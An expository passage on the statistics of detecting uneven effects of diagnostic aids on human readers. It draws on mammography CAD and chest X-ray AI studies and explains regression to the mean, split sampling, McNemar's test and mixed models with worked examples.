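Decisions tended to improve where the software was right and to get worse where it was wrong. The evidence of a difference is modest for cancers, with a p-value of 0.03 from a test on the pairs and 0.045 from one that treats each cancer as a single observation. It is much stronger for normal cases. Readers needlessly recalled 15.5% of the unmarked normal cases without CAD and 9.7% with it, the only one of the four changes in error rate that was significant by itself. On the normal cases with false prompts, needless recalls rose from 18.9% to 20.0%, which chance could explain. Still, 61 better decisions and 52 worse ones come much closer to cancelling out than the 32 and 13 in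 the headline result.

The team later found a similar offset among individual features of the images. For *CAD in mammography* (2008), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues built a database from the paper forms on which readers had drawn and rated each suspicious area. They left out 14 cancers that all 50 readers had recalled both times. In another 45 cancers, an expert had located 82 features that indicated cancer, and the computer aid had correctly prompted 48 of them.

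With CAD, readers rated the correctly prompted features as suspicious 2.0 points more often, and the other cancer features 3.7 points less often. The average change across all 82 features was −0.4 points. The gain only just passed a one-sided test, with a lower bound of 0.01 points, while the lower bound for the loss was 1.2 points. The small average hides effects in opposite directions, and the evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain.

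The forms also showed that in about 13.5% of the recalls of these 45 cancers, the reader had not identified the cancer and was reacting to something else in the image. These recalls still counted as correct. There were 196 of them with CAD and 196 without, while recalls in which the reader did identify the cancer rose from 1,242 without CAD to 1,254 with it. The 2013 re-analysis does not separate the two kinds of recall, so some of the gains and losses it reports may have little to do with whether the reader saw the cancer.

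### Where the estimated effects are largest

The extreme values of the fitted equations look like the strongest evidence of harm to skilled readers. Povyakalo and colleagues list these values for all the cancers and for four subsets. Positive and negative figures are in percentage points.

| Cancers | Largest loss | At skill s, difficulty d | Largest gain | At skill s, difficulty d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
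| All 60 | −22.5 | 0.758, 0.50 | +8.7 | 0.510, 0.28 |
| 45 correctly prompted | −42.8 | 0.758, 0.46 | +10.7 | 0.533, 0.30 |
| 15 wrongly prompted | −16.0 | 0.672, 0.62 | None significant | – |
| 20 interval cancers | −31.6 | 0.367, 0.92 | +26.8 | 0.367, 0.10 |
| 40 found at screening | −30.3 | 0.367, 0.12 | +29.3 | 0.367, 0.70 |

The best of the 50 readers had a skill of 0.758, and the worst had a skill of 0.367. Most of the large effects therefore lie at the very edge of the data, where only one reader constrains the curve and flexible equations often behave erratically.

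The estimates for the worst reader suggest that this has happened. According to these estimates, CAD raises that reader's chance of recalling an easy interval cancer from 66% to 93%, but lowers the chance from 91% to 61% for cancers of about the same difficulty that screening had found. For hard cancers, both effects are reversed. It is hard to see why prompts would help a reader with easy cancers of one kind and hinder the same reader with easy cancers of the other, and instability in the curves is a simpler explanation.

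The 22.5-point loss over all the cancers has its own problem, because skill drops out of the equation for prompted readings at a difficulty of exactly 0.5. The transformed difficulty d′ is then log 1, or zero, and every term that contains skill also contains d′. The equation therefore gives every reader the same 51% chance of recalling the cancer. The equation for unprompted readings has a separate term for skill and gives the best reader 73.5%, which is 22.5 points higher.

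Some of that loss may therefore reflect the form of the equations. That can't explain the whole pattern, because the larger model, which dropped none of its terms, produced much the same map. The confidence interval for the 51% is very narrow, at 48% to 54%, because the estimate draws on readings by all 50 readers, so we can learn little from it about how the best reader performs with prompts. The exact size of the peak is therefore uncertain. The 14.5-point loss in the raw decisions is a safer figure because it depends on the equations only through the choice of groups.

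### Did wrong prompts cause the harm?

A natural explanation is that the software missed the hard cancers and the absence of a prompt reassured the readers. Povyakalo and colleagues say that their finding is consistent with studies, including their own follow-up experiments, suggesting that incorrect output biased readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues set out the reasoning in a handbook chapter, *Computer Aided Detection*. Readers made more errors on difficult cancers when they used CAD. Less sensitive readers would rarely have found those cancers even without it, so the extra errors must have come from more sensitive readers, and incorrect prompts were the plausible cause.

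The argument has a weak step. Without CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled the harder cancers 29% of the time, so they had plenty of room to get worse. (The chapter ranks readers by sensitivity alone, but the 29% covers nearly everyone in the trial.)

In the fitted equations, skilled readers lose up to 42.8 points on correctly prompted cancers and up to 16.0 on wrongly prompted ones. If wrong prompts caused the harm to these readers, the loss should instead be larger on the wrongly prompted cancers. The 42.8-point loss occurs at a difficulty of 0.46, which is on the easier side of the boundary that Povyakalo and colleagues drew.

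This fits poorly with the explanation, but it does not show that correct prompts did the damage. The 42.8-point estimate depends on the best reader's position at the edge of the map and is very uncertain. The interval for that reader's chance of recalling such a cancer runs from 50% to 85% without CAD and from 15% to 46% with it. The estimate must rest on few images, because the software seldom marked a hard cancer correctly. Povyakalo and colleagues count 4 correct prompts among the 15 harder cancers and 37 among the 45 easier ones, which makes 41, although elsewhere they give the total as 45.

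When they checked the raw decisions within each subset, they found no significant effect for the correctly or the wrongly prompted cancers, but they did find one for interval cancers, on which the six best readers lost 12 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 22). The software had failed to mark 11 of those 20 cancers correctly, so wrong prompts could have caused the loss. Other explanations fit just as well, because interval cancers had by definition already gone undetected in one reading and are likely to be hard to detect.

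The study of individual features gives some support to the surprising result, because it again found a loss where the software was right. Using skill and difficulty scores averaged over both conditions, Alberdi and colleagues estimated that the most effective 10–20% of readers were significantly worse with CAD at recognising correctly prompted features of about 50% difficulty. They suggest that prompts may distract these readers, or that seeing many false prompts teaches them to take a faintly suspicious feature less seriously once it is prompted. But both analyses use the same 50 people reading the same films, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a second trial would be.

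The trial data thus show two patterns that are easy to confuse. Readers as a whole recognised fewer cancer features when the software had failed to mark them, and the missing prompts are a reasonable explanation. The best readers also did worse on the harder cancers, but the data are not good evidence that wrong prompts in particular were the cause.

### What the authors claim, and for which cases

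Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and say they grouped the readers and cases after the fact. But their conclusions are less tentative. They write that CAD had "systematic, divergent effects", and present as a novel finding that it can improve or worsen a reader's performance depending on the reader's skill and the case's difficulty. A loss of 13 recalls among six readers can't establish this, especially since they chose the groups from a plot of the same decisions.

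Their methodological advice doesn't depend on that result. They recommend looking for variation between users and between cases, and measuring how much the software's errors overlap with the readers'. In this trial the overlap was large. The software correctly marked 82% of the cancers that were easier for readers but only 27% of the harder ones, where readers needed more help.

The choice of cases limits how far these figures apply to ordinary screening. Taylor and colleagues selected the cancers to cover several types of abnormality and a mix of easy and difficult images. A third of the cases were cancers, and a third of those cancers had previously been missed by a reader. Povyakalo and colleagues acknowledge that such a set does not necessarily represent the women who attend screening. They think the same system could have a positive or negative overall effect with other cases or readers.

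A companion experiment in the trial report gives weak evidence of this. Taylor and colleagues chose 120 cases to favour CAD. A film reader had previously missed all 44 cancers, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that the software had prompted. Among 35 readers, sensitivity was 78% without CAD and 81% with it. The difference narrowly missed significance (confidence interval −0.3 to 6.4 points), but the estimated gain was about five times the 0.6 points in the main experiment.

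The working conditions were artificial too. Each participant decided alone, but in the UK programme two people often read each mammogram and may discuss difficult ones. In everyday work, readers can consult earlier mammograms and medical records, which might change how much notice they take of a prompt. They would also have longer to learn what the software tends to mark. Even in the trial, Alberdi and colleagues observed readers forming expectations about this and sometimes treating the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall the patient.

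## Could the pattern be a return to the average?

Some apparent help and harm is chance variation between two readings. If a reader is right 80% of the time with or without the aid, and the readings are independent, the aid will appear to help in 16% of pairs and hurt in another 16%.

In the mammography trial, readers were right only with CAD in about 7% of their decisions on cancers, and right only without it in another 7%. Repeat readings would be needed to measure directly how often decisions change by chance, but the difficulty of the cancers gives an upper limit. If the 50 readers were interchangeable, each would recall a cancer of difficulty d with probability 1 − d, and chance alone would change a share d(1 − d) of the decisions in each direction. Averaged over the 60 difficulties that Povyakalo and colleagues plotted, this share is about 10%. Real readers differ from each other in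 lasting ways, which makes their decisions more repeatable, so the true figure is lower, but chance could still account for the whole 7% in each direction.

Such noise cancels out on average, but it becomes misleading once an analyst sorts the readers by scores that contain it.

### Sorting readers by a noisy score

Suppose a large group of readers has an average sensitivity of 75%, and the aid does nothing. Each reader's unaided score is partly skill and partly luck. In this example, skill contributes a variance of 36 (a standard deviation of 6 points) and luck a variance of 24 (about 5 points). The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from differences in skill, here 36/60 = 0.6.

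A reader who scores 85% is 10 points above average. On average, 6 of those points are skill and 4 are luck. The luck doesn't carry over to the next reading, so the best guess for that reading is 81%. In general:

expected apparent change = −(1 − reliability) × (observed score − mean)

The reader who scored 85% appears to lose 4 points with the aid, and one who scored 65% appears to gain 4. Because of regression to the mean, the useless aid seems to help weak readers and harm strong ones, while its average effect is zero. This pattern looks the same as a crossing interaction.

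The same formula gives the slope of a line fitted to a plot of change against first score. Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, show that the slope is reliability − 1 when the true change doesn't depend on the starting value. In their example of systolic blood pressure, the standard deviation is 13.6 mmHg between people and 9.1 between one person's readings, so the reliability is 0.69 and the slope is −0.31. Someone who measures 20 mmHg above average will measure about 6 lower next time, even without treatment.

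The plot is biased because luck in the unaided score affects both axes. The horizontal axis shows the unaided score, and the vertical axis shows the apparent effect of the aid, which is the aided score minus the unaided score. A lucky catch without the aid therefore moves a reader right and down, while a careless miss moves the reader left and up. Together these shifts tilt the points downwards from left to right.

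Plotting the aided score against the unaided score avoids the subtraction, but Fontanari and Santos point out that noise still affects the plot. If the aid changed everyone's score equally, the line would have a slope of 1 without noise. With noise, the slope equals the reliability of the scores, which is below 1, so the best readers still appear to benefit less than the others.

An ordinary significance test doesn't help, because it compares the slope with zero instead of with reliability − 1. Fontanari and Santos simulated blood pressure in 100 people whose response to treatment didn't depend on their starting value. The slope was −0.423, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.569 to −0.286. The interval includes −0.31, the slope that noise alone produces. But it excludes zero, so an analyst using the ordinary test could wrongly conclude that people with high blood pressure respond more.

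Whether noise can explain the pattern can depend entirely on how reliable the measurements are. Fontanari and Santos also reanalysed an experiment on 30 lizards that tested whether the animals that already tolerated heat best gained least from a brief exposure to it. The slope was −0.872, with an interval from −1.255 to −0.415. Noise can explain this result if the measurements' reliability is 0.585 or less, but not if they are as reliable as blood pressure readings. Researchers can't work out the reliability from one measurement before and one after, however many lizards they test, so they need a separate estimate of it.

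### A false link among 140 radiologists

The largest demonstration of this problem with a computer aid comes from chest X-rays. In *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) compared how 140 radiologists judged 324 patient cases with and without AI predictions for 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a rib fracture.

The data came from two designs. In one, 107 radiologists from companies that read images remotely each judged 60 cases, 30 with the AI and the other 30 without it. In the other design, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group each judged 60 cases four times, with and without the AI and with and without the patient's clinical history. Two weeks separated the sessions.

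The radiologists and the AI both gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100. The reference answer was the average probability given by five experienced chest radiologists. A radiologist's error is the distance from that answer in points. The effect of the AI is the unaided error minus the aided error, so a positive effect means the AI helped.

The effects ranged across radiologists from −1.295 to +1.440 points. These figures already account for some noise, because Yu and colleagues used shrinkage, which pulls each radiologist's result towards the average. For comparison, the radiologists' unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

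When Yu and colleagues used all the cases to calculate both unaided error and the effect of the AI, the weaker radiologists clearly seemed to benefit more. Each extra point of unaided error was associated with 0.309 points more benefit, or 0.357 after a correction for noise in the unaided error. Both slopes were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

They then repeated the analysis with split sampling, which measures baseline skill on one set of cases and the aid's effect on another. They took each unaided case in turn, calculated the radiologist's usual error from all the other unaided cases, and used the case they had left out to calculate the benefit. A lucky judgement on that case could no longer influence both numbers. The slope was still positive but no longer significant.

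Their derivation shows what changed. Let β be the true slope of benefit on unaided error, and R the reliability of the unaided error. The slopes to expect are:

- with the same cases for both measurements: Rβ + (1 − R)
- with separate cases: Rβ

The extra 1 − R in the first line is regression to the mean. It was negative before but is positive here because the baseline is now an error and the benefit is a reduction in error. The second line is zero when there is no true link, but it understates a real link because noise spreads the radiologists out along the horizontal axis and flattens the fitted line. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by an estimate of R.

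They also tested the 15 findings separately. Three showed a significant link between unaided error and benefit, but none remained significant after a correction for the 15 tests.

Experience was no better as a predictor. Yu and colleagues had data on 136 radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools. They fitted a model to half of the radiologists and used it to divide the other half into those predicted to benefit less and those predicted to benefit more, then swapped the halves. The actual effects in the two groups were nearly the same, at +0.091 and +0.070 points respectively. Dividing the radiologists by their own measured effects gave −0.357 and +0.472, so the effects varied enough for a good predictor to have produced a much larger difference.

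### Do weaker radiologists benefit more after all?

A non-significant result doesn't show that the true slope is zero. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same public data using all 227 available radiologists, including 35 from a third design who read cases without the AI and then again with it. Martin also calculated each radiologist's baseline excluding the case being assessed, but scored every judgement as either right or wrong.

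The AI raised average accuracy from 90.09% to 90.61%, a gain of 0.52 percentage points. The gain was 0.339 points smaller for each standard deviation that a radiologist's unaided accuracy was above average (p = 0.052). On that estimate, the expected gain falls to zero at about one and a half standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence that more accurate radiologists benefit less, and even weaker evidence that the AI reduces their accuracy.

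The link became stronger when Martin compared radiologists with similar calibration, meaning a similar gap between their average confidence and their accuracy. Among these radiologists, the gain fell by 0.685 points for each standard deviation increase in accuracy (p = 0.005). Among equally accurate radiologists, the gain rose by 0.493 points for each standard deviation improvement in calibration (p = 0.026). This makes sense if people who know how often they are right are better at deciding when to take advice. But calibration alone had almost no association with benefit, and Martin had not registered the analysis in advance, so the result is best read as exploratory.

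Martin also ran the joint analysis on a group of 140 radiologists meant to match the original sample. The slope was −0.431, with an interval from −1.083 to 0.221, which is wide enough that the two analyses are compatible. A modest link between lower skill and greater benefit may well exist, but it is much less certain than it appeared in the naive analysis.

### The AI's own errors

One predictor did work. Yu and colleagues grouped the judgements by how far the AI's probability was from the reference answer:

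| Error in the AI's prediction | Effect on the radiologists' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Below 20 points | +0.679 points |
| 20 to 40 | −1.509 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.556 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.569 |
| Above 80 | −16.845 |

The last row covers only 371 judgements, compared with 176,130 in the first. Its confidence interval is wide (−24.288 to −9.403), but the effect is clearly harmful. Multiplying each effect by its number of judgements shows that the total harm in the last row is about a twentieth of the total gain in the first, so even severe harm barely changes the average when it is rare.

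A radiologist's luck can't produce this pattern, because it plays no part in sorting the judgements. Mistakes by the five experts could exaggerate it, though, because they affect both the AI's measured error and the radiologist's. If the experts were wrong about an X-ray and the AI was right, the AI would appear to have made a large error, and a radiologist who sensibly followed it would appear to have got worse.

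The direction of the AI's error also mattered. All the errors above 80 points were overestimates. When the AI's probability was moderately too low, radiologists still did about 2 to 3 points better with it. For pneumonia and consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), the AI's effect was better when its errors were larger, the reverse of the general trend. Yu and colleagues also found no clear trend when they measured how well radiologists separated cases with a finding from cases without it.

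The table may not show how bad advice misleads people. The radiologists saw the AI's real predictions, so the X-rays on which it failed badly may have been unusual in other ways. Comparing aided and unaided judgements within each row is still informative about those X-rays, but it is uncertain how much of the difference between rows comes from the size of the AI's error.

### Does the artefact explain the mammography result?

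Split sampling would remove a weakness in the mammography re-analysis. Povyakalo and colleagues used the same unprompted readings to calculate each reader's skill and as the baseline for measuring the effect of CAD. A reader who happened to catch a few extra cancers without prompts therefore got both a higher skill score and a higher baseline, which made CAD look less helpful for that reader.

Luck could easily have influenced who counted as highly discriminating. Each extra cancer a reader detected, out of 60, added about 0.017 to their skill score. Ten readers scored between 0.60 and 0.65, just below the cutoff for the top six. Detecting three more cancers by luck would have lifted any of them above it.

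The random order of the readings guards against practice effects but not against a return to the average, which appears in the reading the analyst didn't use for sorting, whichever was done first.

Without CAD, the six best readers recalled 36 of 89 harder cancers (40.4%), while all 50 readers together recalled 229 of 748 (30.6%). If the six readers' lead on these cancers was entirely luck, their rate should fall back to the average on another reading, a drop of 9.8 points, even with a useless aid. The observed drop was 14.5 points, and 9.8 is well inside its 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 25.7.

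Even if luck explains only half of the lead, the expected fall is 4.9 points, which is still inside the interval. The expected fall is outside the interval only if luck explains less than about 35% of the lead. A larger share is quite possible, because each reader saw only 15 of these cancers. If all readers were equally skilled, chance alone would give their scores on so few cancers a standard deviation of about 11 points.

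After we subtract a full return to the average, the best readers still show a loss of 4.7 points with CAD, or about four recalls among 90 readings. If we treat the 9.8 points as exact, the interval runs from a gain of 6.4 points to a loss of 15.9, so the trial is compatible with both serious harm to these readers and no harm.

The gain among the other 44 readers is harder to explain as a return to the average. Without CAD, they recalled 89.8% of the easier cancers, compared with 90.1% for all readers, so a full return to the average would raise their score by only 0.3 points. That is a small part of their observed gain of 1.6 points (interval 0.3 to 2.8).

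### Choosing hard cases has the opposite bias

The re-analysis also sorted the cancers by how many readers missed them without CAD. Some cancers will have looked hard partly because an unusual number of readers happened to miss them, and these should look easier on another reading. This makes CAD look better on the harder cancers, so it would tend to hide harm.

The bias is far too small to cancel the other one. Each cancer's difficulty is estimated from about 50 readings, so most of the luck averages out. Even if readers were interchangeable, luck would contribute only 2% to 3% of the variance in difficulty. Without CAD, readers missed the harder cancers 69% of the time, compared with 25% for all the cancers. A return to the average of 2% to 3% of that 44-point gap would change the miss rate by about one point.

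Alberdi and colleagues report the team's earlier estimate, in which CAD made cancers above a difficulty of about 0.6 even harder. This counts slightly against the artefact explanation, because regression to the mean would make these cancers seem easier. But the estimate combines all the readers, so it gives little support to the claim that CAD harmed the best readers in particular.

### Why the authors discounted the problem

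Povyakalo and colleagues discounted regression to the mean because skill and sensitivity without CAD were not significantly correlated across the 50 readers. They give a coefficient of 0.25 and a p-value of 0.08. (The accompanying t-value is −1.79, which has the wrong sign for a positive coefficient.)

This argument makes some sense. If highly skilled readers were no more sensitive than anyone else, choosing them would not select for unusually high sensitivity scores that could then fall back toward the average.

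But a p-value of 0.08 is poor evidence that there is no correlation, especially with only 50 readers. The test also covers all 60 cancers, while the reported harm concerns 15 of them. On those 15, the six best readers scored about 10 points above the average, and regression to the mean would shrink that lead.

Luck can affect readers' scores even if skill and sensitivity are only weakly correlated. Some readers recall women more readily, so they find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. This raises their sensitivity without necessarily raising their skill scores, which can weaken the correlation. A lucky catch raises both, so readers chosen for high skill scores may have had more than their share of lucky catches. To settle the matter, the researchers would need to know how repeatable the readers' scores were, which the correlation doesn't measure.

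### Ways to avoid the artefact

An analyst could apply split sampling to the existing trial data without new readings. For each hard cancer, the analyst would calculate every reader's skill from the other 179 cases, choose the best readers, and compare their decisions on that cancer with and without CAD. If the loss remained, luck on individual cases could not explain it. The method assumes that luck on one case is independent of luck on the others. A reader who was tired for a whole session would do worse on all the cases in it, and leaving out one case at a time would not remove that effect.

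Repeated readings measure the noise directly. If readers judge the same cases twice without the aid, the changes between the two readings show how many decisions would look "hindered" even if the aid had no effect. In the example at the start of this section, that would be 16%, so only an excess over 16% would count against the aid. The repeats also give the reliability that Fontanari and Santos's test requires. Better still, an analyst can sort the readers by one unaided reading and compare the other with the aided reading. The Vietnamese radiologists came close to this design. They read every case twice without the AI, but had the patient's history for only one of those readings.

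Another option is to correct the slope for known noise, but this can leave the estimate very uncertain. Fontanari and Santos tried this on data from 111 blue tits to test whether longer telomeres (the protective caps on chromosomes) shorten faster. The corrected slope was 0.520, with an interval from −0.322 to 1.075. They recommend leaving the slope uncorrected in small studies and comparing it with the value that noise alone would produce.

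Shrinkage deals with a related problem, which is that a list of the readers an aid harms most will be full of readers who had bad luck. The version that Yu and colleagues used, called empirical Bayes, first estimates how much the true effects vary. It takes the variance of the measured effects and subtracts the part due to noise. Each reader's estimate is then a weighted average:

shrunken effect = w × reader's measured effect + (1 − w) × average effect

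where w = true variance / (true variance + noise variance for that reader)

Suppose the average effect is +1 point, the true effects have a variance of 4, and one reader has a measured effect of −5 with a noise variance of 16. Then the weight w is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, and the shrunken effect is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. So a reader who seemed badly harmed has an expected effect close to zero. With many more cases, the noise variance would fall, and the estimate would stay closer to −5 if the harm was real.

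Shrinkage requires a sensible estimate of the noise. Yu and colleagues had difficulty with this for rare findings, where a radiologist could correctly answer "absent" every time and show no variation at all. Shrinkage also doesn't remove the bias from a plot of effect against baseline skill, because the same lucky or unlucky readings still contribute to both.

The simplest remedy is to measure skill beforehand, on different cases and in a separate session. Some of the data needed for the mammography trial may already exist, because Taylor and colleagues used a different set of films in a companion experiment. For readers who took part in both experiments, the unaided results from the companion experiment could serve as an independent measure of skill. A clinic that wanted to give an aid only to certain readers would need such a score anyway, because it would have to choose them before seeing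 how they performed with the aid.

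## Which methods look for variation across cases, and what does each need?

Methods for finding variation range from a table of four counts to machine learning on thousands of cases. The more flexible methods can detect patterns that nobody thought to look for, but they need more data and are more likely to find patterns that are due to chance.

One invented dataset can illustrate all the methods. Each of four readers judges each of four cancers, A to D, ten times without the aid and ten times with it. This much repetition is unrealistic, but it keeps the numbers small. Each cell gives the number of correct decisions without the aid, then with it.

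| Reader | A | B | C | D | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 → 8 | 6 → 10 | 7 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 24 → 28 |
| 2 | 6 → 10 | 8 → 8 | 8 → 8 | 8 → 4 | 30 → 30 |
| 3 | 8 → 9 | 9 → 9 | 8 → 9 | 7 → 5 | 32 → 32 |
| 4 | 8 → 9 | 9 → 9 | 9 → 6 | 8 → 6 | 34 → 30 |
| All | 28 → 36 | 32 → 36 | 32 → 28 | 28 → 20 | 120 → 120 |

The software marks A and B but misses C and D. The breast tissue is fatty in A and C and dense in B and D. Readers are right in 120 of 160 readings with or without the software, so the average effect is zero.

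### Counting switches

The simplest question is whether the aid corrects more decisions than it spoils. To answer it, an analyst needs pairs of decisions, one with the aid and one without, by the same reader on the same case. Pairing up the invented readings gives these counts:

| Cancers | Right both ways | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked (A and B) | 54 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
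| Unmarked (C and D) | 36 | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| All | 90 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

McNemar's test uses only the switches. If the aid makes no difference, a switch is equally likely to go either way, so the two counts should be similar. The test statistic is

χ² = (wrong to right − right to wrong)² / (wrong to right + right to wrong)

McNemar's statistic is zero for all the cancers together, but 144/24 = 6.0 for the marked cancers (p = 0.014) and 144/36 = 4.0 for the unmarked ones (p = 0.046). To test whether the two groups differ, the analyst should compare them directly. Of the switches, 18 of 24 were for the better among the marked cancers and 12 of 36 among the unmarked ones (p = 0.002 for the difference).

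With few switches, the p-value depends on the version of the test. For the unmarked cancers, the "exact" version gives p = 0.065 instead of 0.046. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive at most 5% of the time, but the exact version averaged only 2%, so it also misses real differences. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value and gives p = 0.047 for the unmarked cancers.

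A more serious problem is that all these p-values treat the 160 pairs as independent, although they come from only four cancers. If something peculiar about cancer A makes the prompts helpful, it affects all 40 of its pairs. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes an adjusted test that first works out the net change in each cluster of related pairs:

χ² = (sum of the clusters' net changes)² / (sum of their squares)

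The net changes for A and B are 0.2 and 0.1, so the statistic for the marked cancers falls from 6.0 to 0.3²/0.05 = 1.8, and p rises to 0.18. Two clusters are far too few for this test to be reliable, but the drop shows that the original p-value depended heavily on treating the pairs as independent. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* uses another extension of McNemar's test, which groups decisions made by the same pair of readers.

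*From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* applies McNemar's test to each of three surgeons, who judged 50 cases with and without AI. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% for the senior surgeon (p = 1.000), and from 78% to 88% (p = 0.125) and 72% to 86% (p = 0.039) for the two junior ones. Only the last result is significant, but this doesn't show that the AI helped only that surgeon. The two junior surgeons gained five and seven correct decisions. Their p-values match the exact test if the first changed six decisions from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, and the second changed eight and one. These counts give almost no evidence that the AI helped one junior surgeon more than the other.

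A switch table can also show effects that an average error misses. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and did so again with AI two weeks later. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. But it also matters whether an estimate falls above or below 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 29 of the 560 aided estimates, participants followed correct advice across that threshold to the right side, and in 38 they followed wrong advice to the wrong side.

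The difference between 29 and 38 could easily be due to chance. These counts also leave out switches that went against the AI's advice, so they don't measure the AI's full effect on these decisions. The AI always came second, so its effect is mixed with that of practice.

Researchers sometimes use McNemar's test for a different question. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses it to compare how often people follow wrong advice with how often they reject correct advice. Rejecting correct advice was more common, among both military cadets and the general public. This result doesn't show whether people would have decided better without the advice.

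### Crossed designs and repeat readings

A switch table mixes differences in how cases respond to the aid, differences in how readers respond to it, and chance. To separate them, researchers need a crossed design, in which many readers judge the same cases. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) calls a study fully crossed when every reader judges every case under both conditions. This takes a lot of reading, so many studies are not fully crossed. Of the 227 radiologists in Martin's analysis, only 68 judged the same patients with and without the AI.

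In a crossed design, the measured effect for one reader on one case has five parts:

effect = average + reader's part + case's part + combination's part + noise

A case's part is its average effect across readers, minus the overall average. It is +20 percentage points for A, +10 for B, −10 for C and −20 for D. A reader's part is calculated the same way, and is +10 for reader 1, zero for readers 2 and 3, and −10 for reader 4. The combination's part is what is left over. It would be large if, for example, the prompts distracted one reader on one cancer.

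Squaring these parts and adding them up shows how much of the variation each accounts for. For cases, the sum is 4 × (20² + 10² + 10² + 20²) = 4,000, because each case appears once for each of the four readers. Dividing the sum by the degrees of freedom, the number of parts that can vary independently, gives a mean square.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
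|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 4,000 | 3 | 1,333 |
| Readers | 800 | 3 | 267 |
| Reader–case combinations | 2,800 | 9 | 311 |

In the repeat readings, the variation among a reader's ten decisions on the same case implies that each measured effect has a standard error of about 19 points, or a variance of about 360. The mean squares for readers and for combinations are both below 360, so chance alone could explain them. The data therefore provide no real evidence of a crossing interaction, even though reader 4, the best without the aid, appears to lose 10 points and reader 1, the worst, appears to gain 10.

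The effect does seem to vary across cases. After subtracting the noise, its variance is about (1,333 − 360)/4 = 243, a standard deviation of about 16 points.

Without repeat readings, an analyst would have no separate measure of noise. The analyst could still compare cases by averaging over readers, but couldn't tell a reader's lasting response to a particular case from a lucky guess. Drug trials have the same problem. *Response heterogeneity* explains that finding out whether patients respond differently to a drug requires giving each patient both the drug and the placebo more than once. *Submitted for Your Consideration* points out that repeating only one of the two is not enough. In the mammography trial, nobody repeated either condition.

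Standard analyses of reader studies often discard part of this information. The model in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* starts from one performance score per reader and condition:

score = average + condition's part + reader's part + condition–reader part + error

The condition–reader part can show that an aid helps some readers more than others. But the scores are already averaged over the cases, so the model can't show which cases the aid makes harder.

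*Assessing the Reliability of the OMERACT Juvenile Idiopathic Arthritis Magnetic Resonance Scoring* studied a different kind of aid, an atlas and tutorial for scoring scans of jaw joints. The aid's overall contribution to the scores was small and not significant. But the analysis also kept the cases separate, and among radiologists the combination of aid, reader and patient was highly significant (p < 0.0001), so the aid changed some readers' scores for some patients. The study measured changes in scores, which could be for better or worse.

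### Mixed models and the spread of effects

Real studies are rarely as tidy as a fully crossed design. Readers miss sessions, and some judge more cases than others. A logistic mixed model can handle this. It also answers a question about cases outside the study: how much would the aid's effect vary among other cases like these? For reader i and case j:

log-odds of a right decision = b₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + (b₁ + rᵢ + cⱼ) × aid

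The variable "aid" is 1 with the aid and 0 without it. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ allow for differences in reader skill and case difficulty. The aid's typical effect is b₁, and rᵢ and cⱼ are the amounts by which its effect differs for reader i and case j. The model assumes that each set of differences follows a bell curve around zero. It estimates each curve's standard deviation, which measures how much the aid's effect varies across readers or across cases.

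A rough hand calculation shows how to read it. On the log-odds scale, the aid's effects on cancers A to D are +1.35, +0.81, −0.54 and −0.85. Their mean is +0.19, and their standard deviation after subtracting noise is about 0.88. So for 95% of similar cancers, the effect should lie between about −1.5 and +1.9. For a cancer that readers recall 75% of the time unaided, that range corresponds to a recall rate of 39% to 95% with the aid. The average effect in percentage points is exactly zero, but the log-odds mean is above zero because the log-odds scale stretches differences near 100%.

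If the bell curve is right, the aid does harm in about 41% of similar cancers, but this figure needs great caution. A bell curve centred near zero always has a large part below zero, so the model would imply widespread harm even if the true effects were zero for most cases and strongly positive for a few. Four cases are also far too few to estimate the curve's spread, let alone its shape.

The model also shrinks each case's estimate towards the average, moving cancer D's from −0.85 to about −0.62. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* describes the same use of mixed models for patients who try two treatments repeatedly.

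Analysts can then try to explain the spread by adding measured features to the model. Once the model includes separate effects for marked and unmarked cancers, the remaining differences between the invented cases are smaller than the noise. If a large spread remained, an unrecorded feature would probably be responsible.

A related model estimates the hindered share itself, even when each case has been decided only once. In *Assessing the Treatment Effect Heterogeneity with a Latent Variable*, Yin, Liu and Geng (2016) assume that a single unmeasured trait and the measured features together explain any link between a person's outcome with treatment and their outcome without it. They also assume that the trait follows a bell curve and that its influence depends on at least one measured feature. Under these assumptions the model gives a single figure, whereas the data alone would give only bounds.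 The first assumption is the most important, and nobody can check it because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person.

### Causal forests and sorted groups

With two features, an analyst can try both. In the invented data, splitting by whether the software marked the cancer gives effects of +15 and −15 points, and splitting by tissue gives +5 and −5. With fifty features and all their combinations, the analyst needs to automate the search, and the main danger is overfitting, which means mistaking noise for a pattern.

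If an analyst ranks the 16 reader–case combinations in the invented data by measured effect and splits them in half, the top half averages about +16 points and the bottom half about −16. But with a standard error of 19 points per combination, the same ranking would give about +15 and −15 even if the aid had no effect in any of them.

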